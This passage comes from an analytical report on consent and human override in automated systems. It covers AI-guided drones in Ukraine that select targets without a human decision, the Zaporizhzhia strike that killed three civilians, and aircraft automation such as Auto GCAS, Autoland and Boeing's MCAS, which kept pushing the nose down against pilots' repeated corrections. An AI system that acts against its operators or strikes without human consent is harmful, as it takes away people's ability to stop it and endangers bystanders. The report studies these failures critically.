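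Withdrawing consent also works differently in the two cases. A care directive takes effect when the patient can no longer make decisions, and she can cancel it if she recovers. A commander who has lost the link can still think clearly, so she may know that her directive is now wrong but be unable to cancel it.

Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive that sets out why and who is accountable for it. She does not argue that such weapons are justified. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

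### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, which has the same main title as Devitt's paper, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in loosening the link between a person and each action. They object that "meaningful human control", a phrase used in much of the debate over autonomous weapons, assumes machines with little autonomy and supervisors who manage every detail. They distinguish command, which covers responsibility, authority and leadership, from control, which is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

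One model for consent given in advance is mission command, which many Western armed forces claim to practise. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to choose the means. If the subordinate is a machine, the commander consents to a purpose and a set of limits, and the machine selects its actions within them.

Mission command is in tension with the consent record because it leaves details out of orders. Subordinates who understand the purpose can adapt when the situation changes. A lieutenant ordered to stop rocket fire on a village would not attack a launcher that friendly troops had just captured, even if the orders failed to mention it. A consent record has to include such details in case the machine lacks that understanding. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as "Yes and No" for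 machines, depending on the context. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and decision paths written out. Her approach is safer for weapons, since a gap in a machine's understanding may appear only when the commander cannot reach the machine.

### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Jamming of communications links is common in the war in Ukraine, but it does not affect drones that need no link. The evidence for the earliest reported case of such drones killing people is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, which became public in June 2026. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without a human decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy,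 who runs a Ukrainian drone company, and the Ukrainian government has not officially confirmed it.

Nobody appears to have watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. It was an inference that the autonomous drones had killed them, and soldiers near a front line can die in many other ways. Kokhanovskyy's description of the consent is clearer than the evidence of its result. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

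The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) reports that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, but that once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

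Ukrainian investigators based their account on the wreckage of this drone and others in the city. The drones carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them. The data on the computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted, and officials told Kramer that it included terrain images and code showing what the drone had been trained to recognise. Reporters saw two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The analysis of the code comes from one side in the war, but the hardware supports it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that another Russian model, the V2U, which operated in groups and selected its own targets, similarly lacked control equipment.

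The scope of the human consent differed widely between these cases and the ship's gun.

| Entry | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Chasiv Yar test, as described | Zaporizhzhia drone, as reconstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | Fast objects approaching the ship | Any target | Probably propane tanks |
| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | A chosen area near the front | One petrol station |
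| Number of shots | As many as the ammunition allows | Up to ten, one per drone | One |
| Withdrawal | A switch on board | None once the drones had cut the link | None, since there was no antenna |

The Zaporizhzhia consent was the narrowest of the three in area and number, but it was still consent to an explosion among fuel tanks in a city. The drone failed to get around a building while people were sheltering nearby, and did not mistake anyone for a tank.

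### One yes for an area, or one for each attack

People who think consent to an area and a period is enough can point to older weapons. A gunner who shells a map reference agrees to the strike before the shell lands and may never see whom it hits. Kramer reports the argument that self-targeting weapons are safer than ordinary shells or unguided bombs because they can at least make a decision before striking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who disagrees, describes the related legal view that operators who deploy a system remain responsible for its effects and for taking precautions. The kind of planning Devitt proposes would also give a commander far longer to deliberate than 18 seconds at a console.

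A shell lands within a minute or so at a point the gunner chose, so most of what he knew when he fired is still true. But a drone that searches for an hour selects among objects that nobody knew about when it left. A commander can learn a great deal about the weapon and the rules during planning, but she can't know then that a recovery truck will be towing the launcher at 14:20.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar point about Zaporizhzhia, where the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that systems that learn can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so what the weapon does may differ from its scope on paper. It may also be impossible to check afterwards what the weapon did. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own records.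 Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code partly because it was unencrypted.

Requiring consent for each attack means deciding what counts as one attack. Ten drones sent against a single trench might need one approval or ten. The requirement also in effect bans using the weapon where jamming blocks every message. Many supporters would welcome that, but armies will be reluctant to accept it, because drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets and a drone that can attack without a link needs no pilot.

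The disagreement is small for the ship's gun, whose crew can switch it off, and large for drones sent to attack anything in an area. As Devitt describes it, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position. It wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, and it wants a ban on those that target people. The drones at Chasiv Yar would fail both requirements, while a gun that fires only at missiles could meet them.

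Requiring separate human approval for the final dive might not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia. The operators had already picked a petrol station in a city, and local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming these test drones at civilian objects. A pilot with a live camera might have seen people sheltering and turned away, or might have steered around the building and hit the station's tanks.

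## Flight systems: when the aircraft asks the pilot and when it does not

Automated decisions are better documented in aviation than in war. Airliners carry flight recorders, investigators publish their findings, and pilots and designers want the same outcome. Aircraft therefore provide clearer evidence of what happens when a machine waits for a person's consent, acts on presumed consent, or acts without consent. The four systems below differ mainly in what happens if the pilot does nothing.

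| System | What starts it | If the pilot does nothing | How the pilot refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-link clearance | A controller's message | The aircraft keeps to its old clearance | Answers "unable" |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | A predicted impact | The aircraft pulls up | Uses an override |
| Emergency Autoland | A button, or signs that the pilot is incapacitated | The aircraft lands itself | Disconnects the autopilot |
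| MCAS, as first sold | A high reading from one sensor | The nose goes down, repeatedly | Trims back each time, or cuts power to the trim motor |

### Clearances by data link

A clearance is an air traffic controller's permission to follow a route or change height. Controllers once gave all clearances by voice, but on many flights they can now send them as text to a cockpit display. The crew presses a key to answer "wilco" (will comply), "unable" or "standby".

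Accepting the message does not change the aircraft's route or height. If the clearance contains a new route, the crew of a Boeing airliner can load it into the flight management computer, which stores the aircraft's route and guides the autopilot along it. The new route appears as a draft, and the computer follows it only after a pilot presses a key marked EXEC. For a change of height, a pilot normally sets the new height by hand on the autopilot panel.

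The crew therefore consents twice, once by answering the controller and once by pressing EXEC on the aircraft's computer, and the two responses can conflict. If the crew sends "wilco" but forgets to press EXEC, the aircraft does not follow the route they agreed to fly. They can also press EXEC and then answer "unable", in which case the aircraft has left its cleared route without permission.

If the crew does not answer a request, the old clearance stays in force. In the European system, the request expires after 100 seconds without an answer, and the controller then uses the radio. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, get 27 nautical miles closer in that time, so controllers give urgent instructions by voice. Management by consent works here because the old clearance is usually still safe and the controller can also ask by radio.

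A crew can easily refuse a clearance before accepting it, but doing so afterwards is much harder. Under US rules (14 CFR 91.123), a pilot who has accepted a clearance may deviate from it only after getting a new one, in an emergency, or to follow a collision-avoidance advisory.

Since February 2020, European rules have required most airliners that fly above 28,500 feet to carry data link, so crews now routinely accept clearances through it. The best-known weakness is that a crew can misunderstand the clearance it accepts. Guidance for North Atlantic crews warns about messages that begin with "AT", such as an instruction to climb at 14:30. A pilot who misses the first word may accept the clearance, climb at once and enter airspace that the controller has given to another aircraft. A proof that no aircraft moves without a recorded clearance would not rule out this mistake. Experiments are needed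 to show how carefully pilots read what they accept.

### Pulling up without asking

The US Air Force first tried to keep its fighters from flying into the ground by warning the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why this did not work. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed the warning because they were overloaded, disoriented, focused on something else or unconscious from the force of a turn. Extra training did not help, and experience did not predict which pilots would crash.

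A warning early enough for the pilot to react can sound when the pilot needs no help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, with its wings level. It loses 125 metres of height every second, and a pull-up at 5 g takes about 210 metres more. If the pilot needs two seconds to react, the warning must sound at 460 metres. A pilot who plans to start pulling out at 350 metres will therefore hear a warning on every practice attack. An automatic system has almost no reaction time, so it can wait until a little above 210 metres, when that pilot has already started to pull out.

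The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain ahead. If the two touch, it flies the manoeuvre and then quickly returns control to the pilot. In terms of the first section's inequality, the system acts only when there is no time left to ask the pilot. A pilot who is still diving at that point has almost certainly lost consciousness or misjudged the situation.

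Griffin and colleagues list three requirements, in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If two requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence. The first two are that a recovery must not harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the job. If it might do either, the system goes inactive, however likely a crash is.

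There is a practical reason to rank a pilot's freedom above the pilot's life. The FAA VAIL Project, which describes a ground-avoidance system of this type, explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering and so lose its protection. Unwanted pull-ups can also distract or disorient them.

According to Defence Blog, the system has an override that lets the pilot refuse a recovery. The pilot needs a separate override because the flight-control software can cancel out stick movements during a recovery. The override is mainly useful when the system is wrong, for example because its map shows a hill in the wrong place. Other software monitors the system's components and blocks the recovery if it finds a fault, which leaves the pilot in control.

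Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. A system that failed more than about once in 550 pull-ups would probably have failed during these tests, although they could not cover every situation in service.

The F-16 fleet began using Auto GCAS in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his instructor, flying another F-16, radioed him to recover but got no response. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. Air Force Reserve Command reports that the student later met the squadron at Edwards Air Force Base that had tested the system, and that the squadron's commander recalled a test pilot and a photographer who died in 2001 in a jet without it.

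The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who gave the figures when announcing that Israel would install it (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). These are the manufacturer's figures, but they are consistent with an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

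Counting saves requires a judgement about what the pilot would have done next, which is much harder to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. Between 2016 and 2021 the system activated in three F-22 incidents. Lockheed Martin's development division counted one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three, according to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022).

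Demand for the system suggests that pilots and their commanders accept it. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the head of the US Air Force asking him to speed up Taiwan's installation (自由時報, *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026).

### Emergency Autoland

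Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for a few seconds, whereas Emergency Autoland can finish the flight. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed Autoland with the 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart in mind. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the jet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with its pilots unresponsive before it crashed, killing all six people aboard.

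A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. In Cirrus aircraft, the button is on the ceiling between the pilots' seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's page *Emergency Autoland*. The system can also start by itself after erratic flying, a loss of cabin pressure or a long period without pilot input. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that after erratic flying or an emergency descent, the system first checks whether the pilot responds.

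According to King Air magazine, a message appears in the Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, if nobody touches a Garmin control for 20 minutes. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds it turns red, the chime sounds again and the Autoland sequence begins.

The repeated messages are needed because most pilots who touch nothing for 20 minutes are well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 10,000, and that a healthy pilot leaves the controls alone for 20 minutes on one flight in 20. The first message then reaches 500 healthy pilots for every incapacitated one. If one healthy pilot in ten misses it, and one in 100 of those also misses the amber message and chime, there is one silent healthy pilot for every two incapacitated ones, so silence is then fairly good evidence that something is wrong.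 These figures assume that the second message is a test independent of the first, which it may not be for a pilot whose headset has failed.

Even then a pilot can refuse. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British regulator, describes a delay before the system takes control of up to ten seconds after someone presses the Autoland button and two minutes after an automatic activation. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button cancels Autoland at any time. Frightened passengers could do this by accident, so Garmin designed a touchscreen that keeps their hands away from the flight controls. If they do cancel Autoland, the display shows them how to restart it, according to 50SKYSHADES.

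Autoland also acts without permission from air traffic control. It announces an emergency by radio and, unless terrain is close, flies straight for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. It picks an airport, lands, brakes and may shut down the engines. It does not follow controllers' instructions or detect other traffic, and it will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. Others therefore have to keep clear, which is reasonable when nobody would otherwise be flying the aircraft.

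### The crew that left it on

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a King Air out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft automatically began an emergency descent, and Autoland then engaged. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots decided to leave the system on and watch it, ready to take over, because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "all-or-nothing" function of the emergency systems. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

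By this account, the pilots' silence was deliberate consent. They knew what the aircraft was doing and could stop it by pressing a button, so they came much closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for silent agreement than a missile crew with a short veto window. But the software could not distinguish pilots who agreed from pilots who had passed out, and it repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation". Controllers cleared the airspace and fire engines went to meet the aircraft. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reports that both pilots climbed out on their own. After the landing, controllers expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

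A button for "crew conscious and monitoring" would have prevented that misunderstanding. The pilots tried to explain over the radio, but one reported that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequency. According to The Air Current, Garmin designed the system to work if the pilots could do nothing and gave less thought to what conscious pilots would need.

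The same assumption helped Garmin get the system certified. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and standard automatic landing systems carry two or three sets of equipment to help meet that limit. Garmin argued that an emergency system for smaller aircraft could be less reliable, because passengers without a pilot would probably die without it. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed, though neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which standards had been relaxed.

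This argument does not apply to healthy pilots. If Autoland failed in one landing in 1,000, it would still save nearly everyone whose pilot had collapsed. Two pilots breathing oxygen in a flyable aircraft would probably crash less often than that. The King Air's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although the FAA allows a partly incapacitated pilot to use it.

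In *He Says, She Says*, flying instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the lesson. Joe worries that pilots will learn to push buttons in an emergency instead of flying the aircraft. He does not count the landing as a save, because he thinks the crew would have managed without Autoland. Deanna defends the decision as one the pilots were entitled to make with the information they had, but she would probably have cancelled Autoland herself, and she expects future training to recommend that. They therefore disagree more about whether others should judge the crew than about what a fit pilot should do.

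Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system and that the Colorado landing is still its only recorded activation in an emergency. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding once. Most of the evidence for reliability still comes from Garmin's own tests. The low number of activations is better evidence that false alarms are rare, because healthy pilots have flown these aircraft for many thousands of hours without Autoland taking over.

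### MCAS and a refusal that lasted five seconds

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also acted without requiring the pilot's consent, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted.

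MCAS took its main input from one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could stop the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

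Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back only 2 degrees before letting go. After five rounds the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, as far as one unopposed activation would have moved it. To stay safe, the pilot has to cancel each activation completely while also dealing with the other alarms that a faulty sensor can set off.

The other means of refusal were also unreliable.

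- Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s. Boeing bypassed this protection for MCAS, because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling.
- Two cutout switches disconnected the electric trim motor. They stopped MCAS, but the pilots then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which can be too stiff to turn at high speed.

Pilots also did not know there was an automatic system to refuse. Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, with the FAA's agreement, because it assumed crews would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim and use the existing checklist. But that checklist described continuous stabiliser movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, paused and moved it again.

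In October 2018, the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not fully counteract it. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Their landing shows that a crew could survive the fault, but not that Boeing could rely on every crew to do so.

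By the second crash, in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches but could not turn the wheel at the speed they had reached. They apparently reconnected the motor to get electric trim back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would begin to correct a false activation within about four seconds. According to a US House committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. Response times also varied widely in the ACAS Xu experiments, so a system that relies on pilots to override it needs a realistic estimate of how long they take to do so.

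In November 2020 the FAA ordered changes to the software before US airlines could fly the MAX again. The three most important changes each address a different cause of the crashes.

| Original design | Design required in 2020 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on one sensor | Compares two, and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much | One faulty sensor cannot cause an activation |
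| Can activate again and again | Activates once for each high-angle event | The pilot's correction lasts |
| Can add up to more than the column can counter | Always leaves the pilot enough control | Pulling back on the column is sufficient |

The FAA also required a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, and new procedures and training. The first change, comparing the two sensors, follows the same principle as Auto GCAS, since the software now does nothing when its inputs appear unreliable. The comparison does not help if both sensors are wrong in the same way. In 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at nearly the same position, and its stall protection failed during a test flight that ended in a fatal crash. If both sensors on a MAX gave the same false reading, the crew would have to rely on the other two changes.

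### What the rules give the pilot

In US law, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. Annex 2 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, similarly gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" and allows departures from the rules of the air when safety makes them absolutely necessary.

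The King Air's operator relied on 91.3 to explain its pilots' decision. A separate rule, 91.9, requires pilots to follow the limits in the flight manual, including the limit on Autoland. In an emergency, 91.3 lets pilots deviate from 91.9, but only as far as necessary, so the legal question is whether two healthy pilots needed Autoland to deal with the emergency. Joe Casey knew of no rule that they had broken. The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating.

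These provisions apply to pilots. The certification rules govern whether a manufacturer must build an aircraft that responds to the pilot's commands. For large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329 requires a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot. It also forbids an autopilot from creating a hazard when a pilot overrides it by force. Such a hazard arose at Nagoya in 1994, when the crew of a China Airlines Airbus pushed the column forward to continue a landing while the autopilot, in go-around mode, trimmed the nose up. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died.

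MCAS was not an autopilot, so it fell under a different rule, 25.672, which covers automatic systems that help keep an aircraft stable. The rule requires that pilots can initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. The original MCAS could formally meet this requirement, because a pilot who trimmed promptly and then used the cutout switches would recover. The rule sets no reaction time, so compliance can depend on the manufacturer's assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

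The Air Force approves its own aircraft, so FAA certification does not apply to the F-16. But the priority order of Auto GCAS's requirements protects the pilot's authority more explicitly than either civilian rule does, because the system must yield whenever it would interfere with the mission.

### Europe's levels for AI

EASA has begun to write rules for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its March 2024 concept paper sorts these systems by how much authority the human keeps.

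| Level | What the system does | The human's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Gathers and analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a human decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions that a human directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under human supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can step in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

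In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for making such systems trustworthy. The specifications cover only levels 1 and 2, so they do not yet provide a way to approve a learning system that acts without human supervision.

The four systems in this section follow rules that engineers wrote, so the levels do not formally apply to them, but the levels are still useful for comparison. A data-link clearance fits level 1B, because the crew receives a proposal and decides. Autoland is harder to place because its level depends on the state of the pilot. It resembled level 2B over Colorado, where two conscious pilots were watching, but it would be at level 3B with a single unconscious pilot. A regulator that assigns one level to a product therefore has to decide which state to assume, and Garmin's certification was based on the worst one.

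### Final authority when the pilot cannot act

An unconscious pilot is still pilot in command in name but cannot exercise any authority. The aircraft lands where it does because Garmin wrote the rules for choosing an airport, regulators approved them and an owner bought the system. A passenger who presses the button also makes a decision, but she usually knows far less about the aircraft than Garmin, the regulators or the owner.

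Anna Dietrich, a consultant on the certification of autonomous aircraft, told The Air Current that only a human, or an organisation of humans, can be accountable. If the King Air had crashed, according to the same article, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using Autoland. Yet the manual left out, for example, that the system could not abandon a landing. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for the whole of a flight, asks what information and capability a person must have before others can fairly hold them accountable. The Lion Air captain, who had no description of MCAS and whose overrides kept lapsing, surely had too little of both.

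In emergency medicine, doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking because they can presume that nearly anyone would agree. That is a better justification for an aircraft acting without the pilot than the idea that the pilot still has the last word. The presumption is very strong for a pilot who has passed out in a dive, and strong for one who has collapsed at the controls with passengers on board. It is much safer than a commander's guess about a target, because the pilot's own life is at stake and the pilot's wishes are easy to predict.

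Doctors may not presume consent when a competent patient is awake and refusing. Likewise, a flight system that acts on a pilot's presumed consent needs a way to detect that the pilot is awake and disagrees, and must then stop. Autoland stops when the pilot presses a button. The Lion Air captain countered the original MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times, but each time the software could activate again five seconds later.

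## Whether the person who consents understands what is proposed

An airline crew that answers "wilco" to a data-link clearance may have misread it, or may not know what the aircraft's computer will do with it. In either case, the crew has agreed to something other than what will happen. Researchers have tested pilots, air traffic controllers, students and soldiers to see whether they notice a bad proposal before they approve it.

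### Clearances with a hidden fault

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while answering clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and then refused or corrected. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the aircraft go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

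Some of the faults were in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or acts in an undesirable way. The pilots did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

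A pilot who agrees to a change may not realize everything it will do. Suppose a crew is descending under several altitude limits when the controller moves the aircraft to a parallel runway. When a pilot enters the new runway, the flight management computer also deletes the stored limits, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. The controller still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots of automated aircraft often fail to notice the deletion because they mostly check the instruments where they expect something to change.

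In a simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page containing the evidence of an error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, a cluttered screen full of similar-looking numbers. Other experiments on automation bias have also found that people can look at contradictory information without taking it in.

Pilots whose system loaded each clearance automatically into the computer and the autopilot panel were less likely than other pilots to notice that they had been told to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, they reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Setting an altitude by hand presumably makes a pilot compare it with the current one.

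Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, since one might expect a suspicious pilot to check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so are worse at predicting what it will do.

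The experiment also compared text with graphic displays. Olson's summary does not list the type of display among the factors that made detection worse. He attributes the misses to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do and to the system's poor feedback about its goals and actions. In an older simulator study, a clearance drawn on the electronic map caused less workload than the same clearance in text or speech. But a drawing of the cleared route would not show that the computer had deleted an altitude limit unless the designers included that too.

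In an earlier survey, 206 airline pilots nevertheless strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. In the same survey, 78.2% of them said that automation had surprised them at some point.

The shift is understandable, because consent given in a hurry is a weaker check. But under management by exception, a busy pilot still has to spot the same conflict, without a request for consent to draw attention to it.

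### Objecting too early or too late

In the 1990s, planners proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tested the idea with four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They gave the group mock pages from future rulebooks and a map of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just reported starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed.

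The group considered taking control of every approaching aircraft at once, which one controller called "a mad scramble". Requiring each aircraft to announce its moves would overwhelm the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave nobody sure what those behind them would do. The group also considered broadcasting a warning, but had nothing definite to say in it. One controller finally asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

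Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing and scale of an objection depend on each other. An early objection has to cover many aircraft, because nobody yet knows which are in danger, and it is hard to justify with so little evidence. Controllers who wait have better evidence but may have time to redirect only a few aircraft. The study had one group discuss a static map, so it cannot establish how often controllers would fail. But the researchers set no hard time limit, so the difficulty did not come from slow reactions.

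Experience may not correct a poor understanding of what is proposed. When a controller objects early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether anything would have happened otherwise. The controller may relax, object too late the next time, have a narrow escape and go back to objecting early. Similarly, an operator who vetoes a strike can't tell whether the veto was right if the vehicle drives away before anyone finds out whether it was a launcher.

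An alarm that tells the person when to look is hard to set, because with a low threshold it often sounds before there is much to see, and with a high one the person takes over in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods would prefer the machine to report continuously how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can start asking questions before control passes to her.

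### Approving what the computer suggests

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent with management by exception and manual control. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft that were searching for targets. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and 95% correct for others, and nobody was told which. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

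In another simulation, each operator managed four aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. Management by exception did best on several measures, but it also led to more mistaken attacks on friendly targets. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the ranking depends on how performance is measured. Not having to wait for an answer helps a system finish its schedule, but a commander who cares most about avoiding strikes on the wrong target would rank the same systems differently.

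The US Navy planned a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much the computer should suggest to the operators. They trained engineering students for about an hour and a half, excluded six who did poorly on a quiz, and gave the other 64 a printed mock-up of the screen. Everyone saw a table of data about the missiles, and some also saw icons marking the computer's suggestions.

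Sharkey summarises the Tomahawk research in Cummings (2006), *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, as finding that operators who approved a computer's suggestion were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Cummings and Guerlain kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum. They were willing to let the computer rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, which would be tedious to do by hand for 128 missiles. But an operator may have information that the computer lacks, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear, and she may never use it if she starts from the computer's choice.

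Sharkey's case against single-target approval relies on this research, but results from students working on paper are weak evidence about naval officers. The finding also doesn't cover cases where the suggestion is right, which may be most of them. In the experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with a computer aid that was about 88% reliable were right 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without one.

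The aid therefore helped, but people who used it did about as well as if they had always obeyed it. Someone who always obeys the aid makes all of its mistakes, which is about 12 errors in 100 decisions, compared with 16 for people working unaided. Those 12 errors may still be worse than the 16 if they all involve one kind of object, such as water tankers.

Better software does not straightforwardly solve this. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct proposals has learned that checking them is a waste of time.

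### Soldiers who overrule the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the computer is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

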